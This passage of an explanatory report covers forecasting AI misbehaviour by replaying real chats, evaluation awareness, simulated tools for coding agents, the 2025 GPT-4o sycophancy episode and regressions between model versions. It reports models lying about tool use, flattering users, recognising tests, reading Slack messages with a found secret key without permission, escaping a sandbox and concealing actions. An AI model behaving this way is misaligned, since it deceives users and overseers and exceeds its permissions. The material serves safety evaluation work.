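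2. **Regenerate.** The candidate writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. **Audit.** Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. **Freeze and forecast.** The researchers add any important new kinds to the list and fix a grader for each one. Here a grader is a language model with written instructions for labelling replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of that misbehaviour's prevalence, meaning how often it will occur after release.
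5. **Check.** After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They look for kinds of misbehaviour that the audit missed, and compare the forecast rates with the real ones.

If the researchers rewrote a grader between the fourth and fifth steps, they could not tell whether a difference came from the model or the grader.

Because the candidate writes only one reply, it always answers a message that a real person wrote at that point. But another model wrote the earlier replies, as also happens when side-by-side voting continues past the first question, so the researchers don't see where the candidate's own replies would have led. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. This is some reassurance about common misbehaviour, but less about failures that develop only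 in long conversations.

### Forecasting what will rise and fall

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

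The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of difficult conversations that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. The other method predicts that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

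Nine shared categories and three updates (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4) give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these 13, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. In one typical case, hateful content rose from 17.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4, and the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1.

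The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 changes. The simulation was right on all five, which would happen by luck about one time in 32. Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts. The researchers counted these ties as wrong forecasts, which is fair, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. Without those three, the simulation was right on nine of the ten remaining changes and the challenging prompts on seven, a difference too small to mean much.

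Only four of the 13 changes came from the update to GPT-5.4, the one update for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two. In the 14 cases where the real rate moved by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

### Forecasting how often

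OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measured each forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The median error was 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and anyone who knew the last model's rates could have said which would be common.

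A harder question is whether the simulation does better than assuming that nothing will change. The researchers registered this claim for GPT-5.4 before they saw the outcomes, and chose a scoring rule for it. If p is the forecast rate and K of N real replies show the misbehaviour, the score is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. To test whether chance could explain the difference in averages, the researchers tried every possible combination of swapping the two methods' scores within categories. The simulation did at least as well in 66% of the combinations as it did in the actual results (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim.

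A few categories decided the result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
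| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose. The simulation had the worse average score overall. It would have had the better one if fabricated facts had been left out, but it would have lost by much more if lying about tools had been left out. The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so the error on fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as the simulation's small advantage on extremism. The average therefore barely reflects how well the simulation predicted the rarest and possibly most harmful categories.

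Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. However, assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

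The forecasts were also too low in 12 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. For emotional reliance, where a chatbot encourages a user to depend on it unhealthily, the real rate was three times the forecast. A company deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer forecasts that were too high.

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet calculator hacking provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulation of that release. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in the period, so the audit has passed only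 one test, on a fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

### Corrections after the outcomes

The researchers filed their forecasts publicly and later published what had changed, so readers can follow the results through three versions. The table shows the chance that the simulation would do at least this well by luck.

| Version | Against last model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
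|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, with a more realistic simulation, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers fixed an error in the forecasts from the challenging prompts, which improved those forecasts. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which had been miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7. The wrong number had made a forecast of no change look very inaccurate for that category, when it was actually close.

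Both corrections made the researchers' own method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect them of choosing a flattering analysis. They say the final result against the challenging prompts, which is just under the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, should not count as confirmation. Only the March forecasts were made before the release, when a company would need them, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

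### Replay errors and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the live service, or because people ask the new model different things. After release, the researchers can separate these causes by having GPT-5.4 also answer its own recorded conversations:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations / real rate)

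The first fraction measures the effect of changed traffic, because the model and the replay software are the same and only the conversations differ. The second measures the effect of the replay, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same. Suppose the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000, the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 24, and the real rate is 60. The change in traffic then accounts for a factor of 1.2 (24/20) and the replay for a factor of 2.5 (60/24), so the real rate is three times the forecast. The two errors can also cancel, so a forecast may be accurate partly by luck.

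Williams and colleagues found that the replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users ask. However, all four models were closely related, and a new model that could do something very different might change what people ask much more.

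A single model's misbehaviour rates drift from week to week. In the typical category, they varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release, which may explain some of the drift. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from each model's whole time in service.

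OpenAI now uses the method for releases. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, answer conversations recorded with GPT-5.5. They compared its rates with those from a replay of GPT-5.5, so that any flaw affecting both replays equally would cancel out. They also checked the GPT-5.5 replay against that model's real rates and found a median error of 1.2. That figure excludes error from changes in traffic, so it is not comparable with the 1.5 for full forecasts.

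The simulation predicted two statistically significant changes. Disallowed mental health responses would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies, and disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. The significance test was loose, and would flag about one category in ten even if nothing had changed. The earlier simulation also got the direction wrong for sexual content at all three updates, so this prediction is worth checking against the real rate. OpenAI could not do that kind of check for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing those forecasts for a comparison with the real rates to be fair.

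### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Cues in a test sometimes lead a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Replay should reduce it because the messages come from real users.

Williams and colleagues collected conversations that GPT-5.2 had produced in real use, in a replay and in traditional tests, then asked a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 whether each one came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from each kind of traditional test. The model recognised the traditional tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the conversations it wrongly labelled as tests came from real users trying out the chatbot or asking for help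 with schoolwork.

This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when someone asks, but not that it was thinking about tests while it worked. The researchers therefore examined its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They found remarks about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from alignment tests, which check how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. They found metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work, in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of the samples from traditional tests. On all three measures, the rate in the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

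Some of what triggers these remarks happens in real use as well as in simulations. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* pointed to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that someone has edited since the model last read it.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying one reply is harder when the reply includes actions. The researchers cannot rebuild every website and database as it was on the day of the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that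 the company has since cut its frontier training off from the internet.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate runs a command, this simulator writes what the tool would have returned. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command gets the identical result, including any errors that occurred at the time
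- a copy of the code as it was at that moment, on which it can run commands safely
- a searchable collection of past commands and the responses to them
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

The test used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, another model saw the original ending and a simulated one in random order and tried to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judging model would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time with all of them.

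The judge, a version of GPT-5.4, could no longer tell simulated interactions from real ones. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against this kind of judge, while also improving the judge's instructions. A stronger model might still spot differences. As a second check, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and found rates of misbehaviour close to those in real use.

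OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same approach applied to a later model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitoring model rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as turning off a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4.

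Because both models did the same tasks, McNemar's test applies. The statistic is at least (73 − 34)² / 107, or about 14, well above the 3.84 cutoff, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Despite the overall improvement, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords. In one task, when a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

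In this study, a judge based on Sol chose the simulated Astra ending as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in the earlier study. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative than this comparison because the original traffic came from several different models. But Astra and Sol faced the same tasks, and Astra's reasoning showed these signs more than three times as often, so any clues in the simulation had a greater effect on the newer model.

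When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement but doesn't rule it out, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was generally shorter and less informative than Sol's.

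Evaluation awareness may continue to increase in newer models. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that models can also recognize simulated deployments as tests, because inconsistent tool responses can reveal that an environment is artificial. It also reports that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A company therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is, and it can't correct its forecasts by adding a fixed amount.

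### Privacy and the missing conversations

Replay tests use messages that people wrote for other purposes, such as asking a bank about an overdraft. For the main study, OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and identifying information before the evaluation, and the researchers published only totals and rates.

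These steps reduce the risk to users but do not remove it. A conversation can describe an unusual illness or a dispute with a small employer in enough detail for someone to recognise the person, even without a name. Users also write about relatives and colleagues who never gave permission. Permission to "improve models" is general, so some people who gave it might object to this use. A bank replaying its own chats would have to check what it had told customers, and would be wise to keep the replay and its graders on its own systems.

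The researchers also left out several kinds of traffic:

- Temporary Chats, an option for conversations that users do not want ChatGPT to save in their history
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models
- Codex, except in the separate study of coding tasks
- conversations with attached files, which the replay software could not handle

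Users who withhold their data or choose a temporary chat may be more likely to discuss sex, health or crime, the subjects of several of the tracked categories. The missing conversations could then have higher rates of misbehaviour than the ones in the study, but nobody can tell from the study. Lenders have the same selection problem with applicants they refused. Williams and colleagues accept that their estimates best describe the filtered traffic.

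If the bank's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, it probably uses the API, and the sample excludes API conversations. The bank could use the published forecasts as a rough warning, but it would learn more by replaying its own chats with the new version. It already has the recordings, and it could write graders for its own risks, such as the chatbot quoting the wrong fee.

### A public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who explicitly agreed to have their anonymised chats published. This is clearer than consent given through a general data setting, but people who accept such an offer may not be typical users.

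The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to someone with no other data, but too weak to rely on for a single category.

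Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the chats were more than a year older than the model. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than in the other categories. That figure must use a different measure from their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, because the two are incompatible on the same scale. WildChat did worse on the agent categories because about two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

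Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know that the model was unsure before it gave a confident answer.

WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This might mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves in dangerous situations.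 It might also mean, as Sheahan and Carroll say, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as giving in to bad requests or inventing facts.

Another concern was that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the ranking with a different judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

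## Can a model that wins on average be less safe?

An update can beat the old model on average and still cause more harm if it makes rare but severe errors, like the bank's account freezes. It can also do so if the success measure rewards harmful behaviour, if a small group loses while everyone else gains, or if the new mistakes occur where people have learned not to check. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a success measure rewarding harmful behaviour.

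### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

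The training was part of the cause. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores each reply with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

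Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings 20%, the frank reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery.

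OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model generally did well in offline tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

That A/B test was a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. A company that keeps retraining a chatbot on customer ratings and uses ratings to choose between versions would repeat the mistake with every update. Each version might be only slightly more flattering than the last, so that no single comparison looked alarming.

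Before launch, OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against its other results, which were positive, and launched the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

Early usage and user feedback made the problem clear within two days of the full release. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

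In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery can look successful over a short period because a reply may please someone today but leave them worse off a month later.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the evidence of a problem is only a tester's judgement.
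- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. That is fair in this case, but easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers have doubts about 8 of the bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones. If any doubt could stop a launch, the company would hold back more than three good updates for every bad one. It would do better to investigate the doubts. Here, someone could have asked the testers what felt off and built a test for it within days.

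### Losses in one group

A model's average accuracy can also rise while it gets worse for some of the people who depend on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

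Suppose there are 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are elderly. The old system made 50 mistakes, all on younger patients. The new system makes 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients. The total number of mistakes has more than halved, but accuracy for elderly patients has fallen from 100% to 80%.

Researchers have measured large losses of this kind between different uses of the same language model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four companies' models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human judgements. They gave every version the same two sets of instructions. One asked the model for a grade directly. The other asked it to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the ratings were then converted into a grade.

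| Share of grades that matched the human grade | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions, 2019 data | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Direct instructions, 2020 data | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| Question list, 2019 data | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Question list, 2020 data | 50.4% | 51.4% |

A company that tested this update only with the question list would have seen an improvement, while one using the direct instructions would have seen a net loss of more than a third of its correct grades. Random variation probably doesn't explain the 20-point fall, because the share of matching grades barely changed across three runs of each Gemini Flash model. The researchers found that models lost some correct judgements by applying the criteria too strictly or relying on superficial keyword matches.

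This matters for safety testing because companies increasingly use language models as graders. If the bank updates the model that grades its chatbot's replies, the measured rate of misbehaviour may change even though the chatbot has not. The bank should run the old and new graders on the same replies and have people judge a sample of those that received different grades.

Losses can also be confined to one type of behaviour, such as GPT-6 Astra's more frequent searches for credentials in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks. Neither that study nor the relevance study measured whether an update treated some groups of people worse. An average gain can hide a loss for one group in the same way, but a company can't detect that loss unless it records who the people are, or at least what they have in common.

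### Old correct answers that disappear

A more detailed way to compare two versions is to count the negative flips. The negative flip rate is

negative flips / cases the old model got right

In the bank's shadow run, this rate was 8,000 / 948,000, or 0.8%. Updates to language models can have much higher rates. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of publicly available models on standard tests. On one question, the older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. The table gives some of the results.

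| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old model's correct answers | Lost by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | +14.2 points | 880 | 217 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |
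| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder maths (MATH) | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Programming (HumanEval) | +1.2 points | 125 | 15 (12%) |

Qwen3 gained 2.1 points on the exam questions, a net increase of 63 correct answers, but it missed 365 questions that the previous model had answered correctly and got about 430 right that the previous model had missed. The average change is also a poor guide to how many answers will switch between right and wrong. On the same questions, an update that improved accuracy by 14.2 points lost nearly as large a share of the old correct answers as one that slightly reduced accuracy.

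These rates probably overstate the problem for a company choosing a model today. The models were small, and each gave only one answer per question. On the exam questions, they had to answer without reasoning first, so some of the old correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and losing those isn't a loss of ability. The flip rate was only 3% on school maths, where the old model was right about 90% of the time.

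Guessing doesn't explain all the flips. If it did, they would mostly occur where the old model had been unsure. Sheng and Lu found this pattern on the exam questions, but the old model's confidence predicted flips much less well on the harder maths and on programming. Yu and colleagues also found flips among newer commercial models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1, but wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

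### Mistakes that people don't expect

A negative flip does more damage when someone relies on the old model's answer. Suppose the bank's investigators know that the champion is often wrong about foreign payments, so they double-check those decisions and catch 90% of the mistakes. They have learned to accept its decisions on domestic payments without checking. The bank then switches to the challenger, and the investigators keep working the same way.

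| Mistakes per month | Champion | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign payments, which investigators check | 800 | 300 |
| Domestic payments, which nobody checks | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |
| Mistakes that reach customers | 280 | 430 |

The challenger makes 30% fewer mistakes, but over 50% more mistakes reach customers. A shadow run would show only the drop from 1,000 mistakes to 700, because nobody acts on the challenger's decisions.

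Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with an online game. Workers judged whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective, with advice from an AI. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have a computer find the right answer, for no gain or loss. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a simple rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. Workers who always accepted its advice would break even, so they could only make money by learning when to ignore it.

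After 75 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new Marvin made only mistakes that the old one had also made. For others, it made mistakes on kinds of object that the old one had got right. The teams with these new mistakes did worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved, while the teams without them did better.

Out of 100 objects, a worker who knew the old rule would accept 80 correct recommendations and earn $3.20. Suppose she kept following that rule after the update. If the new Marvin's 15 mistakes all fell among those 80 objects, she would earn 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. If they all fell among the 20 she already avoided, she would still earn $3.20.

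The game was designed to produce this effect. The penalty for a mistake was four times the reward, and workers could not rely on their own knowledge because the researchers had set the correct answers at random. Performance also settled again once workers had learned the new rule. A doctor who sees only a few of the affected patients each month might take much longer to notice the change, and her mistakes in the meantime would affect patients.

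Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining causes such mistakes. They trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000, and calculated a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps (1 minus the negative flip rate). With a standard statistical method, the credit-risk model trained on 5,000 cases ranked borrowers better than the one trained on 200, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.72, but kept only 66% of its correct answers. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers.

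The hospital figure needs careful reading, because a model that loses 60% of the old model's correct answers can be more accurate overall only if the old model was right less than about 63% of the time. The new model may have ranked patients better but given generally higher or lower scores. If so, adjusting the cutoff during a shadow run might have removed many of the changed answers.

The researchers' remedy was to change how the new model learns. Ordinary training minimises L, a penalty for wrong predictions. They minimised

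L + λ × D

where D is the same penalty, counted only for cases that the old model got right, and λ is a number that the developer chooses. With λ at 1, a mistake on one of those cases costs twice as much as any other. At first, raising λ made the models more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility became expensive. Other researchers set a maximum negative flip rate during training, or keep both models and choose between their answers case by case, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

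A company can keep both models, but it is hard to know when to use the old one. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model in three settings, judging risk by how differently the two models behaved. Only one setting showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a programming test, where the method repaired five of 17 flips. In the other two, losing the new model's better answers cancelled or outweighed the benefit. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs for picking questions after seeing the results, so a company using the method on a new update would probably do somewhat worse.

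### How much a stricter promotion rule helps

People who rely on live tests can fairly answer that these are problems with the promotion rule. A bank can keep its A/B test and add guardrails for harm, separate results for each customer group, and a review by experts who can block the launch.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September 2026, suggests that such checks can work. The company had planned to release the model that October. It was more capable at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did more than it had permission to do, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

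An A/B test might well have favoured this model, because users like an agent that finishes the job and can't rate it lower for an action it didn't disclose. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI now had tests for the harmful behaviour itself and gave the results more weight than the gains. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment".

Outsiders can't tell how strict the rule was, or whether there was a fixed rule. The news reports rely largely on one article in the *Wall Street Journal*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but that the *Wall Street Journal* did not identify them. OpenAI also made the decision days after pausing some work on its most capable models because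 an agent had got around its network restrictions, so the company may have been more cautious than usual.

Guardrails also depend on someone choosing the right thing to measure. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its launch process tested for neither. A guardrail that did not rely on users' approval could have prevented that failure. The bank could have its chatbot assess each investment plan twice, once for a customer who says she loves the idea and once for one who says she doubts it, and count how often the assessment changes to match the customer's opinion.

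Even a good measure can miss a problem if the company uses it only before release. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI was tracking emotional reliance, but its simulation predicted only a third of the actual rate. The bank should keep measuring each guardrail after the switch and keep the champion available so it can switch back.

Separate results for each group help most when the groups are large. In the loan test with 36,000 accounts per model, a group making up 2% of borrowers would have 720 accounts under each model. If the challenger raised that group's default rate from 4% to 6%, the bank would need about 1,900 of the group's accounts under each model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Checking many groups also makes it harder for a harmless challenger to pass, as adding guardrails does.

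The bank can do better by returning to its shadow run. A group with 2% of the payments would account for roughly 400 of the 20,000 disagreements, few enough for reviewers to check them all. They could then learn, before any customer is affected, whether the challenger's new mistakes are concentrated in that group. This works only for groups that someone has thought to define, and the bank's database probably has no category for, say, customers sorting out a dead relative's account.

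Live tests are better than shadow runs at showing how people react to new mistakes, because investigators in the challenger's group work with it. However, a short test measures them while they are still adjusting, so it may reject a challenger that would have been better after a month of practice. Interleaving hides the problem completely, because investigators who don't know which model chose a payment can't form habits about either.

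The simplest protection is to tell people what has changed. Before the switch, the bank could use its list of negative flips to warn investigators that the new model is weaker on some domestic payments, and have them check those payments for the first few months. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its promise to publish known limitations should help businesses that build on its models, but someone who asks ChatGPT for personal advice is unlikely to read the release notes.

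## How much traffic does it take to see a rare harm?

A guardrail can block a harmful challenger only if the harm happens often enough during the test for someone to count it. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 conversations, on average, the bank's new chatbot tells a customer that a payment to a thief is safe. At 10,000 conversations a day, about 37 customers a year will get this advice, and some will lose their savings. Yet a test with 20,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of containing no example.

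### The rule of three

Suppose the bank checks n conversations and finds no harm. If the true rate of harm is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can rule out any rate that would make a clean result very unlikely, say less than 5%. The borderline rate is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bank needs 300,000 clean conversations, which takes a month, to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, and 30 million, which takes over eight years, to show that it is below one in 10 million.

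Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that would also depend on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

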